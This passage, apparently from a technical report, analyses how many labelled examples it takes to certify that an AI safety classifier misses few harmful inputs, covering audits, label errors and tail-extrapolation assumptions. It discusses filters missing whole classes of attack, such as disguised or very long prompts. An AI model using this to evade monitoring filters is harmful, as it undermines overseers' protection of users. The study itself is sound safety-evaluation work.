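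The published result closest to a safety filter concerns searches that must not miss relevant items, such as selecting documents for a lawsuit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, ask how many of the rejected items an auditor must label to show that fewer than m of them are relevant. Their proof compares two runs of the same audit. In one, the rejected pool contains nothing relevant. In the other, m randomly chosen items in it are relevant. Until the auditor picks one of those m items, they see the same labels and make the same choices in both runs, and they reach the same verdict if they stop before then. So the auditor gains nothing before then from being able to choose each item based on earlier labels, stop at any time and label the whole accepted pool as well.

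By the theorem, an auditor needs at least 9,000 labels on average to rule out 100 or more harmful inputs among a million that a filter passed. This assumes a 5 percent risk of falsely certifying the pool and a 5 percent risk of failing to certify a clean one. Drawing items at random and certifying only if none is harmful takes about 29,500 labels. Both figures grow in the same way as the pool grows or the threshold of 100 is lowered, so a better audit could save at most a constant factor, here about 3.3. Both are counts of labels on passed inputs, most of them benign, and not of harmful examples.

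Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that labelling only the accepted items gives no useful limit on what the filter missed. Every rejected item could be relevant without changing any label the auditor sees. A safety team that reviews only flagged requests has the same problem, even if it has unlimited unlabelled traffic.

For a fixed threshold, no other exact upper limit is tighter than the Clopper–Pearson limit for any number of misses, among limits that an additional miss never lowers. *On construction of the smallest one-sided confidence interval* (2010) credits Bol'shev (1965) and Wang (2006) with independently deriving the smallest one-sided interval for a single proportion. *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for parameters of discrete distributions* (2014) explains that Bol'shev compared exact bounds with this monotone property. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval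 can be improved, since the Blaker interval always lies inside it, but a miss-rate certificate needs only the upper limit.

### What better training and better statistics can change

A better classifier lowers the false-alarm rate once the developer has enough harmful examples. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the median false-alarm rate with 29,956 harmful examples was 2.7 percent. If better training moved the harmful scores from N(6,1) to N(8,1), that rate would fall to about 0.004 percent. With 1,000 examples, the same improvement doesn't help a distribution-free method, which has to flag at least 94.5 percent of benign inputs either way.

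Such a method also cannot guarantee the lower false-alarm rate in advance. Tong and colleagues say they cannot give theoretical results on false alarms for their umbrella algorithm, because they assume nothing about the data's distribution. The developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on benign examples.

Better statistics can reduce the number of examples a developer needs, but no distribution-free method can go below the zero-miss minimum given by the exact binomial limit. Even a developer who accepts a 20 percent risk of a false certificate needs 16,094 examples. With any such method, a target ten times stricter needs about ten times as many.

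Software testing has the same problem at a more extreme scale. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. Statistical refinements that let testers stop at any time change the constant but not the scaling. Testers can substantially reduce the number of runs only by analysing the code to establish how the program behaves on some inputs, then sampling the rest. Certifying a safety classifier likewise takes on the order of 1/ε examples unless we add an assumption about harmful inputs.

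### Is the hidden cluster contrived?

The argument does not assume that real attacks gather at the score of one particular benign request. It shows that the calibration set looks the same whether or not such a cluster exists, so a developer who is confident that there is none must be relying on other information. The cluster can also be tiny if the target miss rate is low. At a target of 10 percent, it would have to contain a tenth of all harmful inputs, and 29 examples would probably reveal it. At a target of 1 in 10,000, a set of 1,000 examples would include none of its inputs nine times out of ten.

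Filters do miss whole classes of input. For example, a Gemini probe missed 88 percent of attacks inside very long prompts. If only 1 harmful request in 8,800 came in that form, those misses alone would reach a miss-rate limit of 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 harmful requests would include no such prompt 89 percent of the time, leaving the developer with no sign of the problem.

Harmful inputs could also plausibly share a score with benign ones. Some filters that reason before giving a verdict assign nearly every input a score of zero or one, so an attack that fools such a filter usually gets the same score as ordinary traffic. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a similar risk in searching company reports for statements about diversity. Companies often express the idea indirectly or in words that depend on context. A keyword list or a similarity score can exclude those sentences,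 and anyone who labels only the selected sentences will never see them.

Certifying every kind of harmful input separately would rule out hidden clusters, but without assumptions, no sample is large enough to do this. Vovk considers a guarantee that must hold for each individual input rather than on average. If the same exact input has essentially no chance of appearing twice, a valid method must include every possible label in its prediction at least a share 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the target miss rate, however many examples it has. At a target of 1 in 10,000, a filter with that guarantee would flag almost any given benign request at least 99.99 percent of the time.

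## How much labelling does it take to find enough harmful examples?

A developer can certify a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 with 29,956 harmful examples. If 1 percent of traffic is harmful, finding that many by labelling random requests means labelling about 3 million. Labelling only the requests that the filter passed, or mainly the most suspicious ones, hardly reduces the number of labels needed. About 30,000 labels are enough for a weaker guarantee, which limits missed harm as a share of all traffic. These counts assume that labels are correct and examples are independent, and small violations of either assumption can invalidate a certificate or make the filter unusable.

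### The cost of rarity

If a fraction π of requests is harmful, a developer reads 1/π random requests for each harmful one, so certifying a miss rate of ε at 95 percent confidence takes about 3/(π·ε) labels. The table assumes the filter catches every harmful example and a labeller reads one request a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Share of traffic that is harmful | Labels needed | Years of work for one person |
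|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300,000 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 3 million | 25 |
| 0.1% | 30 million | 250 |
| 0.01% | 300 million | 2,500 |

The developer can keep labelling until they have enough harmful examples, because the decision to stop doesn't depend on whether the filter caught them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that the binomial calculation fails when the decision to stop depends on the filter's results, such as when the developer stops early because the results so far look good.

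Lawyers face the same problem in e-discovery, the search of large archives for documents relevant to a lawsuit. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) certify what share of the relevant documents a search has found. They draw a random sample of relevant documents before the search begins, and let the search stop once it has found a set number of the sampled documents. To be 95 percent confident of finding 80 percent of all relevant documents, the search must find all of a sample of 14, or 28 of a sample of 30. This is the rank rule for thresholds, applied to the order of review instead of the score.

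They also found that a larger sample often reduces the total labelling, because with the smallest sample the search must find every sampled document, which can take a very long time. In one of their simulated searches, using 30 relevant documents instead of 14 reduced the most labelling needed in any of 100 runs by a factor of 14. The smallest sample required the least labelling for a topic that made up 0.24 percent of the collection, where finding each relevant document for the sample meant labelling about 410 irrelevant ones.

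A safety developer can similarly choose to collect 47,437 harmful examples instead of 29,956, which allows the threshold to sit at the second-lowest score. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, this lowered the median false-alarm rate from 2.7 to 2.1 percent. At 1 percent prevalence, finding the extra examples takes about 1.75 million more labels. If people review every false alarm and the service receives a million benign requests a day, the larger sample saves about 6,000 reviews a day, so the reviews saved match the extra labels after roughly ten months.

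### Labelling only what the filter passed

Every miss is in the unflagged traffic, so one approach is to label only unflagged requests. Lawyers use a similar test in e-discovery. They read a random sample of the documents that the search left out to estimate elusion, the share of all left-out documents that are relevant.

Labelling only unflagged traffic saves almost no work for a safety filter. At 1 percent prevalence, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 means one missed harmful request per million requests. If the filter flags 2 percent of traffic, the developer has to show that at most 1.02 per million unflagged requests are harmful. That takes 2.94 million labels with no misses, compared with 3 million for a sample of all traffic.

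Auditing only the traffic that a filter does not flag reduces the number of labels needed by the share of traffic it flags. In a worked example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review, and an audit of the excluded sentences needs 300 labels, compared with 431 for the whole collection. A safety filter that flagged 30 percent of traffic would be too disruptive for most uses, so the saving would usually be smaller.

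An elusion test also doesn't measure how many harmful requests the filter caught, which the developer needs to know to calculate a miss rate. In the same example, the auditor labels 300 excluded sentences, finds none relevant, and concludes that the search missed at most 853 relevant sentences, less than 1 percent of the collection. The auditor then labels 500 of the selected sentences, finds 100 relevant, and concludes that the search found at least 4,983. The search may therefore have missed up to 14.6 percent of the relevant sentences.

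Samples in legal practice are far too small to show that misses are rare. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for exaggerating how accurately sampling can measure the share of relevant documents found. A vendor may promise a "margin of error of ±2%", which means a random sample of 2,400 documents. If 1 percent of the collection is relevant, the sample contains about 24 relevant documents. Even if the search found all 24, it could have missed about 12 percent of the relevant documents in the collection.

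Lewis and colleagues describe another common error, in which a legal team repeats a test until it passes. The team searches until it seems to have found nearly every relevant document, then samples the remaining documents and stops if none is relevant. Otherwise, it adds the sample to its training data, continues the search and tests again. As with repeated calibration, five tests that each carry a 5 percent risk of stopping too early can bring the total risk to 23 percent.

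A developer who improves a filter after a failed test needs fresh labels for the next test. To keep the total risk at 5 percent over five attempts, the developer can allow each attempt a 1 percent risk. At 1 percent prevalence, each attempt then needs about 4.6 million labels.

### Concentrating on suspicious traffic

Developers can find harmful examples much faster by labelling the requests that look most suspicious. In stratified sampling, they divide traffic into groups and sample some groups more heavily. Importance sampling gives each request its own chance of being selected and weights each miss by the inverse of that chance. If labellers read one request in a thousand from a group, each miss they find there counts as a thousand misses.

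Suppose a service receives 100 million requests in a month, and the developer knows that 1 million of them are harmful. The target then allows 100 misses. A separate screening model picks out the most suspicious 1 percent of requests, and labellers read them all. They find 900,000 harmful requests, all of which the filter caught. The other 100,000 harmful requests are among the 99 million that the labellers did not read.

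If labellers read one in a thousand of those 99 million requests and find no misses, the developer can only conclude that the filter missed at most about 3,000 harmful requests. That certifies a miss rate of at most 0.3 percent, which is 30 times the target. This takes 1.1 million labels in total. The same number of labels spread at random over all traffic would have included about 11,000 harmful examples. If the filter caught them all, the developer could have certified a miss rate of at most 0.027 percent. To reach the target, the developer needs nearly 3 million labels from the less suspicious 99 percent, in addition to the million requests already labelled.

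No other division of the traffic reduces the number of labels needed. All the misses could be in one group. If that group makes up a share w of traffic, ruling out a miss rate of ε takes about 3w/(π·ε) labels from it. The developer doesn't know which group holds the misses, so each group needs its own 3w/(π·ε) labels. The shares w add up to 1, so the total is again 3/(π·ε).

Stratified sampling helps if the filter misses some suspicious requests. Suppose that in the same month it missed 50 harmful requests, a rate of 1 in 20,000, and that all 50 were in the suspicious 1 percent. Labelling that whole group finds all 50. The developer can then certify the filter if a sample of about 5.9 million of the remaining requests contains no misses, for a total of 6.9 million labels. With random labelling, this filter would pass only 57 percent of the time, even in a test with 105,128 harmful examples,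 which requires 10.5 million labels.

When the developer samples every group instead of labelling one completely, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari compute an exact limit for each group, weight it by the group's share of traffic and add the results. The developer has to divide the 5 percent risk among the groups. Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) had earlier studied approximate intervals for collections sampled in segments, but these are designed to give the right confidence on average and do not guarantee it.

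Harmful examples from suspicious traffic cannot serve as an ordinary calibration set. In the example, the 900,000 harmful requests from the top 1 percent are those that were easy for a screening model to recognise. A threshold based on them alone would not account for the other 100,000, a tenth of all harmful traffic.

### Missed harm as a share of all traffic

A developer can avoid the extra labelling that low prevalence requires by bounding the share of all traffic that is harmful and passes the filter, rather than the miss rate. If 29,956 random requests include no harmful request that the filter passed, then this share is at most 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. The bound holds at any prevalence, because benign requests also count as trials.

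At 1 percent prevalence, this certificate allows a miss rate of up to 1 percent. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, a filter that flags nothing would pass the test 74 percent of the time. The certificate would be correct, but only because harmful requests are so rare.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for AI agents that operate a phone's apps. A model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes. The system carries out actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a second model, which can ask the user to confirm. Conformal risk control limits the harmful actions that the system carries out to a chosen share of all proposed actions, on average over calibration sets.

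With 1,075 labelled actions and a target of 5 percent, the system carried out 90 percent of proposed actions. The harmful actions it carried out made up 2.42 percent of all proposed actions. The miss rate depends on how many proposed actions were harmful. If a tenth were harmful, the system missed about a quarter of those. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the method would need 9,999 labelled actions of any kind, whereas an average guarantee on the miss rate needs 9,999 harmful ones.

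This measure also improves when benign traffic is added. On 150 tasks designed to involve harm, the system carried out harmful actions in 4.37 percent of steps. When Feng and colleagues gave equal weight to 150 benign tasks, the figure fell to 2.19 percent, although the system caught no more harmful actions. The measure worsens when attacks increase. If there were ten times as many attacks, the classifier would miss about ten times as many harmful requests, and the certificate could become false even though the miss rate had not changed.

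Missed harm per request is still useful for estimating how many incidents a service should expect at its current level of attacks. It is a poor basis for comparing filters that receive different traffic, or for predicting how a filter would perform during a surge in attacks.

### When labellers mark benign requests as harmful

If 0.1 percent of the examples marked harmful are really benign, a calibration set of 30,000 contains about 30 benign ones. Suppose these 30 get scores like those of ordinary benign traffic, and the threshold has to be set at the lowest score in the calibration set. The lowest of the 30 will on average score below 97 percent of benign requests, so the filter will flag nearly everything.

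A larger calibration set does not solve this problem. The target allows the filter to miss 1 in 10,000 of the examples marked harmful, but 10 in 10,000 of those examples are actually benign. If these score like other benign examples, the threshold can rise only until about a tenth of benign examples fall below it, so the filter still flags about 90 percent of them. The false-alarm rate is lower if labellers mainly misjudge borderline requests, which tend to score higher than other benign ones.

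Labellers need to be much more accurate than 99.9 percent to keep errors among the harmful examples down to 0.1 percent. Suppose 1 percent of requests are harmful and labellers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 benign requests as harmful. A million labels would then produce a calibration set of 10,000 harmful requests and 990 benign ones, so 9 percent of the set would be benign.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) show in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that this kind of error usually leaves the guarantee intact. They study tasks such as fraud detection, where a calibration set of legitimate transactions may contain a few frauds. For a safety filter, their result means that the average guarantee still holds if the filter passes more than a share ε of the wrongly included benign examples. Most filters easily meet that condition, so the usual effect is more false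 alarms. The same pattern appeared in all nine of their datasets.

Deleting the lowest-scoring examples without checking them is unsafe, because some will be real attacks that are hard for the classifier to detect. When Bashari and colleagues tried the equivalent on one dataset, the error rate rose and was no longer controlled. They recommend having people re-check the most doubtful examples, perhaps 50 of them, and removing only those whose labels are wrong. For a safety developer, re-reading the 100 lowest-scoring harmful examples takes almost no work compared with producing the original 3 million labels.

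The second reading has to be very accurate, though. Suppose the developer has 29,956 harmful examples and the reviewer wrongly removes the lowest-scoring real attack. The threshold then moves up to the second-lowest score, and the risk of a false certificate rises from 5 to 20 percent. Lewis and colleagues similarly note that one labelling mistake can have large consequences under a legal rule that requires a search to find every document in the sample.

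### When labellers mark harmful requests as benign

If labellers overlook a random tenth of harmful requests, the rest are still a random sample, and the developer needs only 11 percent more labels. But the certified miss rate will be too low if labellers overlook the same requests as the filter. Suppose 1 harmful request in 1,000 is disguised well enough that both miss it. Those requests never enter the calibration set, so the filter can catch every example in the set while its true miss rate is at least ten times the target. Collecting more examples with the same labellers will not reveal the problem.

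Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a correction for audits of unflagged traffic, in which the developer divides the limit by the lowest rate at which labellers recognise any kind of harmful request. If labellers recognise every kind at least half the time, the developer divides by 0.5, and the number of labels needed doubles to about 6 million. If labellers recognise 99 percent of harmful requests but never the disguised ones, the lowest rate is zero and the correction gives no useful limit.

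*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) left open whether conformal risk control tolerates wrong labels, and research on conformal prediction with wrong labels has grown since. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) explains that a guarantee calibrated on noisy labels covers future noisy labels, but not necessarily the true ones. It also covers the true labels if, at the chosen threshold, they meet the required condition at least as often as the noisy ones do. Disguised attacks can make the true labels meet it less often, because including those attacks would raise the measured miss rate.

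Other methods try to correct for the errors. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the observed scores as a mixture of scores from correct and random labels, and removes the random part using a known error rate. For a safety filter with a share c of benign examples among those marked harmful, the equivalent calculation is

miss rate = (observed miss rate − c × share of benign requests passed) / (1 − c).

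At a target of 1 in 10,000, this requires a very accurate value of c. If the filter passes 97 percent of benign requests, changing c from 0.10 to 0.11 percent lowers the estimated miss rate by about 1 in 10,000, which is the entire target. In a set of 30,000, that change in c is only 3 benign examples, and chance typically makes their number vary between about 25 and 35.

Overestimating the label error rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) reports that, in experiments on numerical predictions, assuming too little noise made intervals wider than necessary, while assuming too much made them too narrow. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers only errors that are spread uniformly over the labels and occur at a known rate, and neither condition is realistic for attacks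 designed to look benign.

### Near-duplicates

Attackers often send many versions of one prompt, but if the developer draws requests independently from a month's traffic, the binomial calculation still holds for that month, even if half of the traffic is near-duplicates. The calculation fails when examples enter the calibration set in groups, for instance because a tester wrote ten variants of each attack.

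The design effect, the survey correction described earlier, divides the sample size by 1.9 for groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, so the developer needs about 57,000 examples. Kaur advises against putting the reduced sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. The correction is designed to give the right variance, not the right probability of a run without misses.

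Adjusting for grouping is difficult when the filter misses even one example. Dividing 57,000 grouped examples by 1.9 gives a reduced sample size of 30,000. If the filter missed one of the 57,000, counting it as one miss in 30,000 nearly doubles the observed miss rate. Dividing the miss by 1.9 as well leaves about half a miss, but the formula requires a whole number.

Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each group has its own miss rate drawn from a Beta distribution. With the same group size and correlation, a group of ten with no misses counts as about seven independent examples, so the developer needs about 42,800 examples in total. At a correlation of 0.5, the number rises to about 102,000. A developer whose filter catches every example cannot tell which figure applies, because identical results contain no information about correlation.

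The developer also has to count misses and trials in the same unit. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic language model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts (1.2 percent) had a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Dividing those four prompts by the 1,640 responses would give 0.24 percent, which could understate the rate of harmful responses because one prompt can produce several harmful responses.

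Using one randomly chosen variant from each group avoids having to estimate the correlation. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if the groups are independent draws, the exact binomial limit applies to the average share of variants missed per group. This average weights every group equally, so an attack that accounts for half of all harmful traffic counts no more than one tried once. The sample size is the number of groups, so certifying a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 groups.

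## Which added assumptions reduce the number of examples, and what do they risk?

A developer can try to certify a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 from about 1,000 harmful examples by assuming that the lowest scores follow a smooth curve, or that all harmful scores follow a bell curve. Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of harmful examples the classifier must catch without a miss from 29,956 to about 7,550, but only if it justifies 90 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most one in a million. All of these assumptions concern harmful inputs too rare to show up reliably in the calibration set, so the set can do little to check them, even though a small group of disguised attacks would invalidate any of them.

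### Extending the curve of the lowest scores

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that extrapolates from moderately rare events to very rare ones. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods larger than any on record. For a safety filter, the very rare event is a harmful input with an extremely low score.

1. Place a cut-off at the score that 5 percent of the examples, or 50 of them, fall below.
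2. Measure how far below the cut-off each of the 50 scores lies.
3. Fit a curve to these distances.
4. Follow the curve down to the score below which it predicts only 1 harmful input in 10,000, and place the threshold there.

The curve is the generalized Pareto distribution. It gives the share of harmful inputs that score more than y below the cut-off as

0.05 · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is the scale and ξ the shape. At a shape of zero the formula becomes 0.05 · e^(−y/σ). A positive shape means a longer tail, and a negative shape means that no score lies further than σ/|ξ| below the cut-off. Theorems from the 1970s show that the tail of almost any ordinary distribution approaches this form as the cut-off moves outwards. They do not tell the developer whether the lowest 5 percent is far enough out.

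Five percent is 500 times the target, so the threshold lies at a distance of

y = (σ/ξ) · (500^ξ − 1)

below the cut-off. That is 3.6 scale units for a shape of −0.2, 6.2 for zero and 12.3 for 0.2. Fifty scores can barely tell these shapes apart, because the standard error of the estimated shape is about 1/√50, or 0.14. If the developer assumes zero and the true shape is 0.2, the filter misses 8.8 in 10,000. Estimating the shape to within 0.05 would take about 1,500 scores below the cut-off, and therefore about 31,000 harmful examples. The exact binomial method needs fewer than that and makes no assumption about the tail.

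In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, harmful inputs have scores from N(6,1) and benign ones from N(0,1). The ideal threshold is 2.28 and the cut-off is 4.36. The table shows the threshold for each shape when the scale matches the average distance below the cut-off.

| Assumed shape | Threshold | False-alarm rate | True miss rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.57 | 0.5% | 3.0 |
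| 0 | 1.76 | 3.9% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 41% | below 0.001 |

If a developer picks the most convenient shape, the classifier's miss rate is three times the target. Allowing for a shape of 0.2 instead makes the classifier flag 40% of benign traffic.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, take the cautious option of replacing the best estimate of the extreme score with a confidence limit. They divide the permitted error between the estimate and the risk that the limit is wrong. For a filter with a target miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer could estimate the score that 1 harmful input in 20,000 falls below, then use a lower confidence limit that has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of being above the true score.

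The tests used simulated data with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration points and targets from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The plain estimate fell short of the target when samples were small and targets were strict. The most conservative confidence limit met the target on average in every setting where the underlying forecasts were ideal. However, with 1,000 points and a target of 1 in 100,000, computing that limit caused numerical problems in the software in 85 percent of runs.

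Pasche and colleagues also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, calibrating on ten years of data and testing on the next 38. At a target of 1 in 10,000, ordinary conformal prediction gave only an infinite upper limit on the flow. The new method gave finite limits, and the river exceeded them no more often than the target allowed. But the target allowed the river to exceed them on only 1.4 days in the whole test. Even if it had never exceeded them in those 13,900 days, the 95 percent upper bound on the exceedance rate would be about 2.2 in 10,000, assuming the days were independent. The test also stopped at 1999 because the river's behaviour changed markedly afterwards. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no finite-sample guarantee, and that no method can have one beyond the range of the data without further assumptions.

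### How well do such forecasts work for language models?

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a similar extrapolation to predict rare dangerous answers. They chose 19 questions about chemical and biological hazards and had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that the model under test would give a particular harmful answer, or a key word from it. They then tried to predict the results for much larger sets from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts.

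The method converts each probability p to −log(−log p) and takes the ten highest values. It fits a straight line between these values and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed them, then extends the line. This amounts to fixing the shape parameter at zero, so ten points are enough to fit the line. The paper argues that this choice is plausible by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and gives evidence that the lines are often roughly straight.

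The experiment closest to estimating a miss rate predicted the share of prompts that would give the key word a probability above a fixed level, when that share was too small for the sample to be likely to include such a prompt. Predictions from 1,000 prompts were typically wrong by a factor of about 6, so a prediction of 1 in 10,000 would typically mean a true rate as high as 1 in 1,700 or as low as 1 in 58,000. Averaging the predictions from many random samples cut the factor to about 2.4. Much of the error therefore came from luck in drawing the sample, which a developer with only one small sample can't average away.

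In another experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. They are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they are too low too often for a certificate at 95 percent confidence, which may err on the unsafe side at most 5 percent of the time.

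The conditions were also favourable. One model generated all the prompts for a given question from a single instruction, so the prompts probably resembled each other more than real attacks do. The small and large sets came from the same source, and the paper leaves the effect of a change in source to later work.

A developer can check the fit by plotting the 50 lowest harmful scores against the curve. A bad fit is a good reason to abandon the method. The method also doesn't work with coarse scores, since a filter with 11 distinct scores has no smooth tail to extend. But a good fit gives little evidence about scores below the lowest one in the set. If 1 harmful input in 1,000 is a disguised attack that scores like benign traffic, a set of 1,000 harmful inputs has a 37 percent chance of containing no such attack. The fitted curve would then be the same as if these attacks did not exist. The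 filter would miss nearly all of them, and its true miss rate would be about ten times the target.

### Assuming a bell curve for all harmful scores

The tail fit uses only the 50 lowest scores, but a developer who assumes that all harmful scores follow a normal distribution can use all 1,000. That is enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation well. The ideal threshold then lies 3.72 standard deviations below the true mean. To allow for estimation error at 95 percent confidence, the developer sets the threshold 3.87 sample standard deviations below the sample mean.

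In the running example, this puts the threshold at about 2.13, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent, compared with a median of 2.7 percent for the distribution-free method with 29,956 examples. With only 100 examples, the threshold would be 4.24 standard deviations below the mean and the false-alarm rate would be about 4 percent. If the assumption is true, it reduces the number of examples needed more than any of the statistical refinements in earlier sections.

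In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020) developed a method of this kind for medical diagnosis, where datasets often have too few patients for the umbrella algorithm. One of their examples is a lung cancer dataset with 31 cases of the rarer type, while the algorithm requires 59 held-out cases for a 5 percent target.

The paper's model, linear discriminant analysis, assumes that the measurements in each class follow a multivariate normal distribution and that both classes have the same covariance matrix, which describes how the measurements vary together. A score that is a weighted sum of the measurements is then also normal. The method computes a confidence limit for the mean score from held-out cases and bounds the variance using the direction in which the training measurements vary most. It combines these two bounds to set a threshold, which it can do for any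 target miss rate, however few cases are held out. The variance bound requires a large enough combined training sample. The paper describes this condition as "impossible to check", though simulations suggest it usually holds.

They tested the method on 118 breast cancer patients, with 22,215 gene measurements for each. They split the patients at random 1,000 times and allowed a 10 percent risk of exceeding the target. In the table, a miss is an error on the class they wanted to protect.

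| Target miss rate | Umbrella algorithm: splits above target | Umbrella algorithm: false alarms | Normal model: splits above target | Normal model: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no threshold | – | 2.1% | 66.3% |
| 8% | no threshold | – | 1.5% | 56.5% |
| 9% | 11.1% | 44.8% | 1.5% | 53.6% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 44.8% | 1.5% | 51.5% |

The normal model gave a threshold where the umbrella algorithm could not, but it flagged more than half of the other patients. The normal model's variance bound covers the worst direction among all the measurements in the score, so it can be very loose. In one simulation with 2,000 measurements and 300 cases per class, the method never exceeded its target in 1,000 runs, but its false-alarm rate was 82 percent, compared with 25 percent for the umbrella algorithm. Tong and colleagues still recommend the umbrella algorithm when there are enough cases and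 the score depends on more than a few measurements.

These simulations drew their data from the normal model itself, so they could not show what happens when that model is wrong. They also used targets between 5 and 20 percent. The threshold for a 10 percent target is 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, where there is plenty of data, but the threshold for a target of 1 in 10,000 is almost three times as far out.

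Assuming the wrong distribution can cause large errors. As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in each set instead of a line to the top ten. The typical forecast of how often dangerous prompts occur was wrong by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 prompts and about 11,000 with 1,000 prompts. The paper attributes these errors to underestimating the tail. More data made the forecasts worse, presumably because it made the fit more precise in the middle of the distribution without correcting the tail.

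Mild departures from normality also affect the miss rate. If the scores follow a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which has slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution, a threshold 3.87 standard deviations below the mean misses 7.5 in 10,000 harmful examples. A standard test for heavy tails would usually detect the difference with 1,000 examples, but often not with 100. Passing such a test is therefore stronger evidence of normality in a larger sample, though still mostly for the middle of the distribution.

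A threshold set with the normal model can miss a hidden cluster of attacks even if the calibration set includes one of them. In the running example, suppose one of the 1,000 harmful scores is 0, from a disguised attack. This barely changes the mean or the standard deviation, so the threshold falls only from 2.13 to 2.05, and the filter still misses 98 percent of similar attacks. The rank rule, which follows the lowest scores, would have set the threshold at 0. A developer who looked at the data would notice the problem, since the score of 0 is six standard deviations below the mean, and a normal distribution produces such a score about once in a billion draws. But deleting that score as an outlier would remove the only sign of the cluster.

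Later work has often kept the normal model for building the score but dropped it for setting the threshold. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies molecules by properties such as whether they cause mutations. One of its two classifiers assumes normally distributed data, which makes it possible to derive the best score and bound the excess false alarms. Both classifiers set the threshold with the umbrella algorithm, so an error in the normal model can increase false alarms but cannot invalidate the limit on the serious error. The umbrella algorithm also has a minimum sample size, so this approach would again need 29,956 held-out examples for the running target.

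### The debate over ultra-reliable software

Software engineers have long faced the same problem with aircraft controls and nuclear protection systems. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that such systems need. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) write in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the amount of failure-free testing required is infeasible.

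One miss in 10,000 is a modest target by comparison. A computer might run 30,000 automated tests of a program in an afternoon. Testing a safety classifier becomes impractical at much higher miss rates because people have to find and label each harmful example.

One reply to the 1993 argument is to count other evidence alongside the tests, such as the quality of the design and the record of similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor states a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on what they know before testing, and updates it with the test results to get the posterior. 95 percent posterior confidence means that, after this update, the assessor assigns the claim a probability of 95 percent.

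The prior has to contain real information to save many tests. A uniform prior, which treats every miss rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, reduces the requirement only from 29,956 clean examples to 29,955. The Jeffreys prior is another common default, and some regulatory guidance suggests it. It reduces the requirement to about 19,200 because it gives a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 an initial probability of 0.6 percent, compared with 0.01 percent under the uniform prior. The choice between these two priors changes the count by about a third, although neither contains specific information about the classifier.

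### Assuming the worst about the rest of the prior

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the miss rate is at most one in a million". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim being certified.

For a target of 1 in 10,000 and a run with no misses, the worst prior has two points. It puts the 90 percent at exactly one in a million, the rate within that range at which a clean run is least likely. It puts the other 10 percent just above 1 in 10,000, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as possible. After n clean examples, the posterior confidence is

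0.9(1 − 10^−6)^n / [0.9(1 − 10^−6)^n + 0.1(1 − 10^−4)^n].

This reaches 95 percent at n = 7,548, about a quarter of the usual requirement. The saving depends almost entirely on the initial confidence.

| Initial confidence in a miss rate of at most one in a million | Clean examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 51,900 |
| 50% | about 29,700 |
| 80% | about 15,700 |
| 90% | about 7,550 |
| 95% | none |

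An assessor who starts out 50 percent sure gains almost nothing, and one who starts out 95 percent sure doesn't need to test at all. The initial belief must also be about a miss rate well below the target. If the assessor is 90 percent sure only that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the worst prior puts all the probability at or just above that rate. Tests without a miss cannot distinguish between these rates, so confidence stays at 90 percent however many examples are tested.

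Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. A conventional calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 percent sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

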